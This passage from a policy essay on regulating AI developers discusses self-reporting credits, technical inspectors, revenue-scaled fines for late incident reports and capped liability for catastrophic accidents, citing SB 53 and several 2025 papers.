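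Companies may have used the policy to confess minor violations, but its design also encouraged this by excluding violations that had caused or might cause serious harm. A scheme for AI should instead give the largest reductions for reporting serious intrusions, as long as the company had tested properly and stopped the harm. The workshop participants also favoured giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies, which would let a developer explain a weakness without revealing it to criminals.

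### Inspectors, current standards and fines that matter

*Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000) finds that credit for self-reporting reduces the need for inspections but cannot remove it, because a company has little reason to confess if nobody would otherwise find out. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

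An AI inspector should be able to repeat some of the developer's tests, check what a test computer can connect to, and order a dangerous test to stop. Inspectors would also be useful under the due-diligence offence, because they could tell a court whether the company's precautions worked. Few governments employ enough people with these skills, and Ziosi and colleagues say that even California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

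The list of specific breaches would need frequent revision. The legislature could fix the basic duties and let the regulator update the required tests, with enough notice for companies to comply. As Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, the law could cover companies based on their annual spending on AI research instead of the computation used to train a particular model, so that a developer could not escape it by training more efficiently. Internal use needs particular attention, because *The Conscience Fallacy* cites METR's argument that testing just before release comes too late for risks that arise during development.

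Fines should increase with the company's size. If the penalty for a late report were 0.01% of annual revenue per day, a company with revenue of $50 billion would pay $5 million a day, or $140 million for a four-week delay, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Revenue is a poor measure for a new laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing, so the law could use research spending if that is higher.

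Even large fines cannot cover the losses from a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict but capped civil liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, but it leaves a developer with no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap. Fines for specific breaches are more useful for preventing those losses, because a court can impose them before anyone is hurt.
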